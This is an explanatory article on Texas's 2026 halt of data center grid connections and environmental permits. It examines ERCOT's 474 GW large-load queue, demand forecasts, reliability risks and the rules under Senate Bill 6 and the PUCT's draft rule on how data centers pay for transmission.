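# The 2026 Texas freeze on data center grid connections and permits

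## What Texas halted, and which bodies were involved

In 2026 Texas halted two kinds of approval that a new data center may need. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, stopped new data center connections to the state's main electric grid until officials had audited the projects waiting to join it. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data center projects. The permit freeze ended in mid-November, after Abbott lost his bid for reelection. The connection pause was still in force in early December.

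The orders were a change of course for Abbott, who said in November 2025 that he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development," according to *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026). Nine months later he warned that the industry's growth could endanger the grid, and Democrats and Republicans across the state were opposing data center projects over concerns about electricity, water and pollution.

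### Data centers and the grid

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. The chips that run artificial intelligence use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so they need cooling equipment, which uses more electricity and often water. Many sites keep diesel generators for backup, and some developers build gas-fired power plants next to the computers.

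A megawatt (MW) is a million watts of power, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the expected draw of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 GW. At peak load, the campus would use as much power as 313,000 median American homes. It is the flagship of a wider project led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

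A watt measures how fast a customer is using energy at a given moment, not how much it uses over a month. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, so a grid needs enough power plants and lines to meet peak demand, the highest draw it will face, even if that lasts only an hour or two on a hot afternoon. GovTech (2026), citing federal figures, reported that peak demand on the main Texas grid reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, up from the earlier record of 85.5 GW. A data center that runs day and night adds its full draw to the peak unless it cuts back. Five campuses the size of Abilene's would together draw more than the 5.6 GW increase between the two records.

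Interconnection is the process of studying, approving and building a customer's link to the grid. This is a small job for a house, but a customer that draws as much power as a city can overload lines and transformers far from its own site, so engineers first have to model its effect on the grid. According to the venture capital firm a16z, the grid operator has to determine whether the grid can support the added power at that location without falling out of balance, and what the necessary upgrades would cost. The local utility can't build the link and switch it on until the operator has settled both questions.

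In Texas, the biggest electricity users wait for grid connections in the large-load queue. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, defines a large load as one of 75 MW or more. By August 2026, requests had reached 474 GW, more than five times the record peak demand, and data centers accounted for about 90%, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). But a request costs far less than a data center, and the law firm Foley & Lardner reminded landowners in *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) that a place in the queue does not guarantee that anyone will build.

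### Who decides what

Texas divides the power to approve or refuse a data center among several bodies, so Abbott needed more than one order.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the nonprofit organization that operates the state's main grid. It balances supply and demand, runs the large-load queue and studies how new customers would affect the system. Local utilities and cooperatives deliver the power. ERCOT's grid is one of three major grids in the continental United States, along with one in the east and one in the west. It supplies about 90% of the state and more than 26 million people, according to an April opinion article, *The US needs a data center deal* (2026). The neighboring grids serve the rest of Texas. According to Foley & Lardner, about 50 counties are outside ERCOT, in places such as El Paso, parts of the Panhandle and the far east of the state.

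The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) regulates electricity and oversees ERCOT. The commission sets the rules for who pays for new lines and the terms on which large customers may connect to the grid, while ERCOT does the engineering. Senate Bill 6 expanded the commission's role. Under that law, an existing power plant needs the commission's approval before it can leave the market to serve a data center, according to *The grid's woes just got bigger in Texas*, published by the trade publication Latitude Media.

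The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues air pollution permits, which cover gas plants and diesel generators at data centers, and permits for stormwater runoff from building sites. It has no authority over the grid. Some data centers need both kinds of permit, and others need only one. In *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026), a campaigner at the advocacy group Public Citizen explains that the developer of a large site needs a stormwater permit before clearing land, grading or digging. TCEQ can therefore stop such a project before work on the site begins by withholding that permit.

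The Texas Water Development Board estimates how much water the state will need, partly by surveying large users. The Gilmer Mirror reported that as few as 28% of data centers had responded to a mandatory survey on water use, and on September 14, 2026, Abbott told the board to penalize those that had not. He also told it to work with ERCOT to collect the missing information, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Orders Halt to Texas Data Center Permits Pending State Audits* (2026). The board's role in the halts was to supply information, and it did not issue the permits that Abbott froze.

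Governor Abbott appoints the commissioners of the PUCT and TCEQ, but he does not run the grid connection queue or sign permits. Instead, he wrote to the heads of the PUCT and ERCOT in June and August and to the executive director of TCEQ in September, telling each what to do and, in most cases, setting a deadline.

Changing the law is up to the Legislature, which meets in regular session only every other year. The last regular session ended on June 2, 2025, and the next opens on January 12, 2027, according to Data Center Frontier's *Texas Tightens Oversight of Data Center Development*. All these events therefore happened between sessions. The governor can call a special session sooner, and some people urged Abbott to do so.

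The timing mattered because the agencies can act only within existing statutes. When Abbott asked the PUCT and ERCOT in June what more they could do, the commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, replied on July 17 with a list of steps already taken and a request that the Legislature give them more authority. Abbott left several measures to lawmakers, including water-efficient cooling, setbacks from neighboring property and an end to outdated tax incentives. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, welcomed the extra scrutiny in the August order but told The Texas Tribune (2026) that without legislation the directive was "all hat and no cattle." Miller had a point about the order's legal footing, since a letter is easier to withdraw than a statute, but ERCOT immediately responded to the order by postponing its planned study of new connections.

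### From conditions to halts

On June 10, in his first intervention of the year, Abbott directed the PUCT to make data centers "fully fund" the electric infrastructure that serves them, so that households would not pay for it, as the Office of the Texas Governor announced in *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). This directive halted no projects, because developers willing to pay could still go ahead. Starting in August, no data center could move through interconnection until the PUCT and ERCOT finished their audit, and a project that failed to comply would lose its chance to connect.

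| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 10 | Abbott directs the PUCT to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need |
| August 3 | Abbott orders the connection pause, to last until ERCOT and the PUCT complete the audit |
| September 21 | Abbott orders the permit freeze at TCEQ |
| November 3 | Abbott loses the election for governor to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat |
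| November 13 | Abbott's office sends TCEQ the notice that ends the permit freeze |
| By November 16 | TCEQ resumes its normal review of data center permits |

In a November notice, Abbott's office told TCEQ that grid officials had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities, The Gilmer Mirror reported in *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). This was only one of several subjects he had asked them to examine. ERCOT had not yet published its findings and planned to report them to the PUCT on December 10, almost four weeks after the notice.

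### What the halts covered and what they left alone

Abbott's September letter instructed TCEQ to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects," but TCEQ can withhold only the permits it issues, which for data centers are mainly those for air pollution and stormwater. Grid connections require a separate approval, which Abbott had halted seven weeks earlier through different bodies. TCEQ resumed reviewing applications in mid-November. Some accounts have described Texas as freezing all new permits for data centers, an understandable mistake given the letter's wording, but that description overstates what was halted and is now out of date.

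Abbott also wrote in the letter that "no other state agency shall move forward" with approvals related to data centers until the PUCT, ERCOT and the water board had the information they wanted. Read literally, that covers every state agency with any say over a project. But he addressed the letter to TCEQ, and the dispute that followed was about TCEQ's permits. Abbott's press secretary said the freeze applied to approving permits, not processing them, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. So staff could keep working on applications during the freeze.

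City and county decisions lay outside both orders. San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, had adopted its own moratorium in June, before Abbott acted. Counties have much less power to act. Hill County passed a moratorium but reversed it after a developer sued for $100 million, as Huffman recounts in *The Data Center Debate Is Asking the Wrong Question*. Huffman also cites a Texas Tribune analysis that found nearly half of the state's planned data centers would be on unincorporated land, outside any city, where counties have no zoning authority. Those projects had no local zoning permit to freeze, so the state's approvals mattered more.

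The August directive paused pending projects but did not affect data centers already in operation, as the law firm Linklaters pointed out in *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. In both orders, Abbott withheld particular approvals rather than banning construction generally, so the effect on a Texas developer depended on which approvals its project still lacked. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, by contrast, had announced in July a year-long pause on building the largest data centers.

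Foley & Lardner read the connection pause as covering every data center in ERCOT's queue, regardless of its size or whether it was meant for AI, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary cloud storage. The pause did not target factories and other large users, but it may have affected some of them, because ERCOT responded to the order by postponing Batch Zero, the first group of large loads it planned to study together. ERCOT had designed that process for requests of 75 MW or more, including those that were not for data centers.

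Foley & Lardner pointed out two gaps in the pause to clients that August. The pause probably did not apply to sites in the 50 or so counties outside ERCOT, because projects there never enter ERCOT's queue. It probably also did not apply to data centers powered entirely by plants built on site. Latitude Media likewise noted that Abbott had declared a moratorium on grid connections, not on data centers.

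Abbott appears to have issued the September order to close both gaps. A developer who builds a gas plant to avoid the queue needs an air permit for it, and TCEQ's authority covers the whole state, including El Paso. For eight weeks, a large new project had little chance of avoiding both halts unless it already held its environmental permits. The gaps reopened when TCEQ resumed normal review in November. A data center that plans to run on its own gas turbines can now apply for permits as usual, while one that needs power from ERCOT still has to wait for the audit.

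## Counting the demand: what the 474 gigawatts measure

ERCOT knows little about most of the load in its queue. A developer asks the local utility for power, and the utility passes the request to ERCOT, which starts tracking it before any engineer has studied the site. ERCOT vice president Jeff Billo told the board in June that for many requests it has only the megawatts wanted, the timing and a basic location, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*. Some developers had not confirmed where they would connect to the grid. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that a project can enter the queue without financing or a committed customer.

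A developer may also file requests at several sites for a single project, because it can't know in advance which site will get power first. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* described many of the requests as apparent "phantom" loads from hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, which were shopping among sites. A company that wants one 500 MW campus and files at four sites adds 2 GW to the queue but will use at most 500 MW.

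Texas has started asking developers to disclose overlapping requests. In an August presentation to the PUCT, ERCOT (2026) listed "substantially similar interconnection requests" among the disclosures developers must make to qualify for Batch Zero. The utility AEP Texas asks for similar information before it counts a project as compliant with Senate Bill 6, Data Center Frontier reported. Billo told the board that some requests without a study were speculative, while others were stuck in backlogs at the utilities. A missing study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a request is speculative or a duplicate.

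### How the queue grew

The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that ERCOT was tracking 56 GW of requests in September 2024 and 205 GW by late October 2025. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* put the total at 226 GW in November. Billo gave 438 GW for late May 2026, and Abbott cited 474 GW on August 3, more than double the November figure.

Little of the new load had reached the stage of study. In August 2025 ERCOT was reviewing studies for 82 GW of a 188 GW queue, according to a lawyer whom S&P Global quoted from a conference in Austin. ERCOT's report for April 2026, as Data Center Frontier summarized it, had 93.7 GW under review out of 445.8 GW. The queue had grown by about 258 GW and the amount under review by only 12 GW. (The April total is higher than Billo's figure for late May, so ERCOT's counts do not form a perfectly consistent series.)

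The largest category in the April report was "no studies submitted," at 321 GW, or 72% of the total. The label is slightly misleading, because ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) defines the category to include megawatts that ERCOT reviewed and did not approve. Those megawatts stay there until someone finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels. If ERCOT approved 600 MW of a 1,000 MW request, the other 400 MW would remain in the queue.

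Data centers account for nearly all the recent growth. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) reports that they made up 72.9% of the queue in December 2025. Cryptocurrency mines made up another 8.8%, sites combining the two 1.2%, and hydrogen plants and other industry the rest. By June 2026 the data center share was almost 90%, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). At 90%, data centers would account for about 427 of the 474 GW, leaving about 47 GW for all other large customers. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the share at about 70% that same month, but it counted projects rather than gigawatts. The two figures are compatible if data centers tend to be bigger than the other projects in the queue.

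On August 19, ERCOT president Pablo Vegas gave a Texas House committee a newer breakdown of requests, as of July 28 (*ERCOT Update*, 2026). The categories add up to 498 GW across 688 projects, more than the earlier 474 GW.

These totals are a useful measure of ERCOT's workload. The Texas Tribune reported that ERCOT had designed its old process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025 alone. ERCOT also has to review many submissions more than once. Developers seeking a place in Batch Zero had to supply a computer model of how their site would behave on the grid, and about 18% of the 290 models ERCOT had reviewed by August 20 were acceptable the first time.

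Billo had warned the board that the total would become "a little bit less relevant" after July 10, when ERCOT was due to stop tracking requests under the old process. Abbott cited the total in his order three and a half weeks later.

### From requests to likely demand

ERCOT has narrower figures than the 474 GW. Officials estimated that as much as 200 GW could qualify for Batch Zero and that 65 GW was the most likely to be built by 2032, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. For loads that have cleared every step, ERCOT (2026) publishes monthly figures for the megawatts it has approved to energize, or switch on, and the power those customers draw.

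The table compares each amount with the record peak demand set on July 22, which was 91,134 MW by ERCOT's preliminary count. Utility Dive still cited that peak as the record in September, after a very hot August.

| Measure | GW | Multiple of record peak |
|---|---|---|
| All large-load requests, as cited on August 3 | 474 | 5.2 |
| Data center requests (about 90%) | 427 | 4.7 |
| Most that could qualify for Batch Zero | 200 | 2.2 |
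| Most likely to be built by 2032 | 65 | 0.7 |
| Approved to energize, July 2026 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Highest draw by approved loads, July 2026 | 4.4 | 0.05 |

Only the second row is limited to data centers. The others include factories and other large customers, so data centers account for less than the full 65 GW.

Most of the drop from the full queue to 200 GW comes from projects with no existing study that would qualify them for Batch Zero. The breakdown Vegas presented lists 315 of these, totaling 274 GW. Another 47 projects, totaling 20 GW, had a study but missed the July 10 deadline for the computer model. Together, the two groups account for 59% of the gigawatts requested.

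The remaining 205 GW or so is still not a forecast. About 114 GW of it belongs to projects that may get less power than they asked for, because ERCOT has yet to work out their share. The estimate has also changed quickly. In its June newsletter, ERCOT (2026) expected "roughly 100+ GW" to qualify, about half of what passed the first screening a few weeks later.

The 65 GW figure matches what ERCOT calls base load, which in Batch Zero means mature, fully studied projects that will receive all the power they requested without another study. Vegas counted 150 of these projects and another 49, totaling 25 GW, that might join them. Base-load projects average about 430 MW, compared with about 800 MW for the other projects in the queue, so the less certain requests tend to be larger.

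The 65 GW figure is the best starting point for estimating future demand, but it measures how far projects have advanced through ERCOT's process. ERCOT has not estimated how many of the 150 projects will keep their financing and open on time. It was also still checking their eligibility and planned to disqualify any that failed the check or did not respond. But some projects in the 114 GW group will presumably be built too.

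### How Texas forecasts demand

Every year ERCOT prepares a long-term forecast of peak demand, starting from its own economic forecast and adding what utilities report about their large customers. In the preliminary version from April 2026, peak demand reaches 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, four times the current record. Large loads make up more than 250 GW of the 2032 figure, according to The Texas Tribune. When ERCOT published the forecast, it called it "not a prediction of what will be built," and in its June newsletter it acknowledged that few in the industry found the 368 GW figure credible for market planning.

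State rules let ERCOT ask the PUCT to adjust such a forecast. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two methods.

One method relied on a historical realization rate, the closest thing Texas has to a study of how many queued projects get built. ERCOT would take the data centers and other computing loads identified in a 2025 survey as due to start by March 1, 2026, and calculate how many had switched on. It could then discount new requests accordingly. The notice described this method but didn't give the rate. Even a precise rate would be a limited guide to today's queue, because it would come from projects that were due within months of the survey, and most queued projects are at a much earlier stage.

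The other method was to count only the large loads in Batch Zero. ERCOT preferred it, arguing that the industry had examined the Batch Zero criteria more closely and that the study would produce a plan for building transmission lines. On June 18 the PUCT agreed and told ERCOT to use the base-load figure.

This choice replaced a statistical discount with a cutoff that counts every project qualifying as base load in full and excludes all other large loads. The forecast will be too high if many base-load projects fail, and too low if many of the excluded projects get power by 2032. The advantage is that anyone can check the criteria, whereas the April forecast relied on whatever developers had told their utilities.

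The connection pause then delayed the new forecast, which was supposed to be more believable than the queue total cited in Abbott's order. ERCOT had expected to have the adjusted number by mid-August. After the order, it postponed the final classification of projects and recommended waiting for that before publishing anything. It warned that this would delay its reliability assessment and perhaps the December report comparing supply with demand.

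Other forecasts are far below 368 GW. *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) reports that in late July ERCOT expected demand to double by 2032, which would mean roughly 180 GW. Utility Dive cited an ERCOT projection of 154 GW by 2035, evidently from a different edition or scenario, and a 120 GW projection for 2030 from the consultancy Ascend Analytics. Ascend expects a shortage of power plants to limit demand. According to its analysis, reported in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026), more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection will not have matching generation online by 2030.

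ERCOT is much better at predicting demand from existing customers than from unfinished buildings, which account for most of the disagreement over 2032. In June it forecast a summer peak of 92.2 GW, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas grid operators project confidence despite anticipated record demand* (2026). That was about 1% above the July record.

### What has been built so far

Large loads are connecting more slowly than the queue is growing. By July 2026 ERCOT had approved 9,456 MW to energize, up 580 MW from February. Those customers' individual peaks in July added up to 4,370 MW, up 372 MW from February. Over the same five months, developers added tens of gigawatts of requests.

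Approved customers were drawing less than half of the power ERCOT had cleared them to use. Approvals therefore overstate near-term demand, just as requests overstate approvals. The gap doesn't mean that half of the customers had failed, because a big data center adds load over several years.

Contracts are a firmer sign of intent. AEP Texas said it had 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 that met the requirements of Senate Bill 6, 88% of it from data centers and crypto mines, Data Center Frontier reported. Contracts for that much load at a single utility make it hard to dismiss the whole queue as speculation. AEP added that the timing depended on whether enough resources would be available.

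The energy data company Enverus published a more cautious forecast in June, before the deadlines had passed. Of the 197 projects it assessed, it expected 55, totaling 21.7 GW, to get into Batch Zero and another 62, totaling 37 GW, to wait for a later batch (Haubert 2026, *ERCOT Large Load*). ERCOT's list was much longer, and its first screening found 326 projects eligible. The verification that followed could narrow the gap.

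### The risk to reliability

Abbott justified the August order by warning that demand growing this fast could make the grid unreliable, according to the Office of the Texas Governor. The 474 GW figure doesn't support that warning because it counts requests, which draw no power, and ERCOT can refuse to connect a customer the grid can't serve. Texas also has far too few power plants, existing or under construction, to supply that much load.

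The claim is more plausible when applied to the 65 GW. If all of it were new and ran at full power during a peak like July's, demand would reach about 156 GW. Peak demand would have to grow by around 10 GW a year until 2032, whereas the record peak rose by less than 6 GW in total between 2023 and 2026. Some of the 65 GW may already be connected, since ERCOT's audit plan distinguishes Batch Zero loads that "have yet to energize" from the rest, but even half of it would be a very large increase.

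Whether the grid could meet the demand depends on what gets built and the hours when it can supply power. Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, Latitude Media reported, but solar and batteries have driven much of the expansion, and data centers keep running after dark. Solar supplied 32% of the power at the July 22 peak, which came in the late afternoon. In its outlook for that month, ERCOT identified 8 to 9 p.m. as the hour of greatest risk, though it put the chance of an emergency at under 1%. Gas plants could fill the evening gap, but by late 2025 developers had withdrawn about 35% of the projects proposed for a state fund for new gas plants, some citing a shortage of turbines, Energy Central reported.

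ERCOT's position in July was similar to Abbott's, but conditional. It told lawmakers that continued growth might create reliability risks unless the generation mix changed, according to *Texas power demand could double with data center surge* (Webb, 2026).

There was much less evidence of danger in 2026 itself. The grid broke its demand record repeatedly in July with "no emergencies, not even close," according to Doug Lewin, who works on energy markets for Google and credited solar power. Google has an interest in the growth of data centers, but Utility Dive's account of the summer also describes record demand without shortages. Approved large loads drew at most about 5% of the record peak. The data centers and crypto mines that were waiting only for ERCOT's permission to switch on in 2026 would need another 6.6 GW, spread over five years.

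Data centers that suddenly stop using power pose a risk that could arrive much sooner. When a fault disturbs the voltage on the grid, a data center may disconnect to protect its equipment. If several do so at once, supply suddenly exceeds demand. ERCOT reported in June that four groups of large loads could together drop more than 3,200 MW (less than 1% of the queue) during a fault if every approved load grew to full size, although none of the groups was yet running at a dangerous level. Its operations report for July listed eight events in 2026 in which large loads had trouble riding through a disturbance. On July 9, before Abbott ordered the pause, the PUCT approved a standard that requires large computing loads to stay connected through such faults.

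## Making data centers pay for grid upgrades

A new data center brings two kinds of grid costs. It needs its own link to the grid, usually a high-voltage line and a substation at the site. It may also need upgrades to the shared transmission lines, which carry power over long distances for everyone. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, an August opinion article in the Texas Observer, compares the link to a driveway and the shared lines to a highway.

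Charging a data center for the line that connects it to the grid is fairly simple, because nobody else will use that line. But a new transmission line elsewhere on the grid may serve a data center, an oil field and a growing suburb at once. Texas adds up the yearly cost of all the shared lines on the ERCOT grid and divides it among everyone who uses them.

### How Texas divides the cost of shared lines

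A user's share of transmission costs depends on how much power it draws during four peaks a year. ERCOT finds the interval of highest total demand in each of June, July, August and September, then averages each local utility's demand over those four intervals. A utility that accounted for 10% of demand at the peaks pays 10% of the next year's transmission costs and recovers the money from its customers. The industry calls this method 4CP, for "four coincident peaks."

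Texas bases a customer's transmission charges for a whole year on its power use during four intervals. Each lasts 15 minutes, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026), so a large industrial customer can lower its bill considerably by using less power during them.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the shared lines cost $4.8 billion a year and that demand at the four peaks averages 80,000 MW. The charge is then $60,000 a year per megawatt, and a data center that draws 500 MW around the clock owes $30 million. If it cuts its draw from the grid to 100 MW at each peak, by postponing some of its computing or running its backup generators, it owes about $6 million. The lines still cost $4.8 billion, so other customers pay the missing $24 million.

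The data center's operator can't be sure in advance which 15 minutes will count, so it has to cut back on many hot afternoons. If it fails to cut back during one of the four peaks, the data center's average rises to 200 MW and its bill to $12 million.

According to K&L Gates, PUCT staff concluded that some large customers were avoiding charges this way without reducing the grid's costs by a similar amount. The staff also faulted the method for ignoring winter shortages, and expected flexible users such as crypto mines and some data centers to make the problem worse. 4CP has some merit, since customers who cut back on the hottest afternoons do reduce the summer peak. But the lines that feed a 500 MW site have to carry 500 MW whenever it runs at full power, including on winter mornings that have no effect on its bill.

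### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 partly to avoid stranded costs. These arise when a utility builds equipment for a customer that never arrives, or leaves early, and everyone else has to pay for it. The law told the PUCT to set standards for large loads, which Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* outlines. A developer meets the requirements in roughly this order:

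1. The standards apply if a new or expanded site will need at least 75 MW.
2. The developer pays at least $100,000 for an initial study of whether the grid can serve the site.
3. It proves that it owns or leases the land, or has some other legal interest in it.
4. It discloses any "substantially similar" requests and describes its backup generation.
5. It puts up financial security, set in dollars per megawatt, and contributes to the cost of its link.
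6. Once connected, it may have to cut its demand in a grid emergency.

The PUCT applied the last requirement in July to a data center that will take power from a neighboring wind farm. The site must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in an emergency (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). ERCOT has to send an order to shed load through the local utility because it can't order a data center to do so directly. The commission has asked lawmakers to change this.

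The law left most of the details to the PUCT, which divided them among several rules. The commission had adopted its forecasting standards by July, according to *Texas PUC Responds to Abbott on Data Centers*, a summary by the think tank Texas Policy Research. The Texas Register (2026), the state's official journal of regulations, published the rule on large loads beside existing power plants in the spring. The commission published draft standards for connecting to the grid in March and adopted a softer version on September 18, according to DiGangi's (2026) *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

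| Subject of the rule | What it sets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts | Which large loads ERCOT counts when planning the grid | Adopted |
| Large loads beside existing power plants | Terms for taking power directly from a plant | Adopted in spring 2026 |
| Connection standards | Study fee, disclosures and financial security | Adopted September 18, 2026 |
| Transmission costs | How large loads pay for their links and the shared lines | Proposed July 9, 2026; final rule expected by December |
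| Voluntary cutbacks | Incentives to use less power before an expected emergency | In development in July 2026 |

So when Abbott ordered the connection pause on August 3, neither of the two rules that decide what a data center pays was final.

### The $50,000-per-megawatt payment

The March draft included a security deposit, which the developer could recover under certain conditions, and a nonrefundable fee. Each was set at $50,000 per megawatt, so a 1 GW site would have owed $100 million in total, based on the terms in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026). An early draft of the Batch Zero rules had set the nonrefundable fee alone at $100,000 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT's Proposed Batch Zero Process*.

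The PUCT reduced the nonrefundable fee when it approved the Batch Zero rules on June 18 (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*), then dropped the fee from the standards it adopted in September. It kept the deposit for Batch Zero. Most large loads had to post $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to enter the study, according to the lawyer Jessica Soos in *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

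Under the draft, a data center that ran at full size for five years would get its deposit back, according to the Texas Observer. If the developer walked away, the utility would deduct what it had already spent on the project and return one-fifth of the rest. For example, if the utility had spent $10 million on a 1 GW site, $40 million of the deposit would be left. The developer would get $8 million, and the other $32 million would go toward lowering transmission rates.

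The September rule is easier on developers. After a utility reports that a customer isn't using its reserved capacity, the utility has 60 days to deduct any unpaid amounts from the deposit and return the balance, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). With the same $50 million deposit and $10 million in unpaid costs, the developer would get back $40 million instead of $8 million. The utility also doesn't report the capacity until the project is 24 months behind schedule, rather than six.

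These changes make the deposit a weaker test of whether a developer is serious. Under the draft, a developer that reserved power for a project it might never build risked tens of millions of dollars. A developer that backs out under the final rule loses only what it owes the utility and the cost of having its money tied up.

The study fee is an even weaker test. The PUCT chose the legal minimum of $100,000 for every applicant, or about $1,333 per megawatt for a 75 MW site but only $100 per megawatt for a 1 GW site, so the fee gives developers no reason to ask for less power. The commission kept the option to change the fee once it has better data on study costs.

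The deposit doesn't seem to have shrunk Batch Zero much either. Four days after the deposits were due, the projects that had passed ERCOT's first screening still totaled about twice the gigawatts ERCOT had expected in June.

### Abbott's June directive and the regulators' reply

In his June 10 letter, Abbott (2026) directed the PUCT to ensure that connecting data centers would lower residential electric bills, which goes further than requiring the centers to cover their own costs. He gave the commission and ERCOT until July 17 to report on their powers and recommend legislation, and gave the commission until July 31 to "initiate action to reduce residential ratepayer transmission costs."

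A new data center can lower other customers' bills if it pays more toward the shared lines than it adds to their cost. At the $60,000 rate in the earlier example, a 1 GW site that runs at full power through all four peaks pays $60 million a year. If serving it requires new shared lines that cost $40 million a year, other customers save $20 million, but if the lines cost $100 million a year, other customers pay $40 million more. If the site cuts its demand to 200 MW at the peaks, it pays only $12 million, and even the $40 million lines would raise other customers' bills.

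PUCT staff had already outlined a plan in May to make large users pay a minimum amount, according to *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* (Webb, 2026). On July 9 the commission approved a draft rule for public comment, its *Proposal for Publication of Amendments to §25.192 and §25.193* (2026).

The draft would replace the four summer peaks with 12, one for each month, and measure each over 30 minutes instead of 15. That would include winter and make the peaks harder to avoid. The bigger change is a minimum bill for large loads. A data center would pay according to the greatest of its contracted demand, its highest draw in the past year and its average draw at the 12 peaks.

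A data center with a contract for 500 MW would therefore pay for at least 500 MW, no matter how little it used at the peaks. Cutting its use at the peaks, which saved it $24 million a year in the example, would save it nothing. Billing would start as soon as the capacity was available, even if the data center was unfinished, and continue monthly for 20 years. The minimum bill would also discourage developers from holding capacity they don't need, which the September rule makes fairly cheap.

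A drawback of the draft is that large loads would no longer save on transmission costs by using less power when the grid is under strain. The commission asked for comments on a compromise that would base the minimum partly on demand during grid peaks. It also asked whether the minimum should decline over the 20 years.

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most of the steps PUCT chairman Thomas Gleeson listed in his July 17 reply to the governor's letter had begun before the letter, as part of carrying out Senate Bill 6. Gleeson asked lawmakers to require data centers to register with the state and to let regulators contact them directly in an emergency. He also wanted data centers covered by a law that keeps certain foreign-linked companies from controlling critical infrastructure.

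A week later Abbott released the reply and said in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026), "Residential ratepayers will not foot the bill for this industry's growth." This was premature because the main protection was still a draft, open to comment until August 11, and the commission did not expect to finish it until December. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told the Tribune that how large users would pay for infrastructure was not fully resolved.

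By July 31, the PUCT had "initiated action" to reduce households' transmission costs, which was all the letter required, but it had not reduced them. Even if the commission finishes on schedule, it will first apply the new method when it next sets the yearly charges, so households are unlikely to see any effect before 2027.

The September rule also reduced the money available to lower transmission rates. The July draft would have required utilities to use connection fees and forfeited deposits for that purpose, but the commission then eliminated the fee of $50,000 per megawatt and arranged to return more of the deposits. The fee would have raised $3.25 billion if it had been paid on all of the 65 GW that ERCOT considers most likely to be built by 2032.

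### The $33 billion in new lines

The most expensive part of the highway is a planned network of 765-kilovolt lines. Power lines lose less energy at higher voltages, so these can carry large amounts of power across the state. Life:Powered (2026), an advocacy project critical of the plan's cost, estimates that the part serving oil and gas operations and data centers in West Texas would cost nearly $14 billion, and the part in the eastern half of the state more than $18 billion. It estimates that together they could add over $3 billion a year to transmission charges.

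If the owners of the 65 GW of likely new load had to pay the full yearly cost of the new lines, they would pay about $46,000 per megawatt each year. The one-time fee that the PUCT dropped, $50,000 per megawatt, would have covered little more than one year of that cost. Most of the money will have to come from yearly transmission bills, so the minimum bill matters much more to households than the fee did.

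On July 31, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and state Senator Charles Schwertner, both Republicans, urged the PUCT to reject pending applications for $33 billion of these lines, Webb reported. The lines had become a political problem for Abbott in rural areas, where many residents did not want them nearby. Rejecting the applications would spare all customers the cost of the lines, including any built for data centers that never open. But oil and gas producers could use the lines too, and data centers left out of Batch Zero may wait years for new transmission.

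Under the July draft, a data center developer would pay cash for its own link to the grid, and the utility could not charge other customers for the same work. The draft leaves open whether the developer should also pay directly for shared lines farther away that the grid needs mainly because of the data center. The commission asked whether to treat lines recommended by a batch study as part of the link when they serve a particular load. If it does, the developer would pay for them; otherwise, all users would share the cost, with the data center contributing through its minimum bill.

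The Texas Observer article argues that a data center should pay for any line it makes necessary unless others benefit enough to justify sharing the cost. This principle is sensible but hard to apply when ERCOT studies dozens of projects together. If five campuses and an oil field all need the same line, ERCOT can calculate how much power each will draw from it, but probably none of them is the sole reason for building it. A minimum bill avoids disputes over who made a line necessary by charging every large load at the same rate, even though some require far more new construction than others.

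### The sales tax exemption

A data center that pays all its grid costs can still receive public money through the tax system. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from the 6.25% state sales tax on servers, cooling equipment, electricity and other purchases. To qualify, a project must meet minimums for size, investment and jobs.

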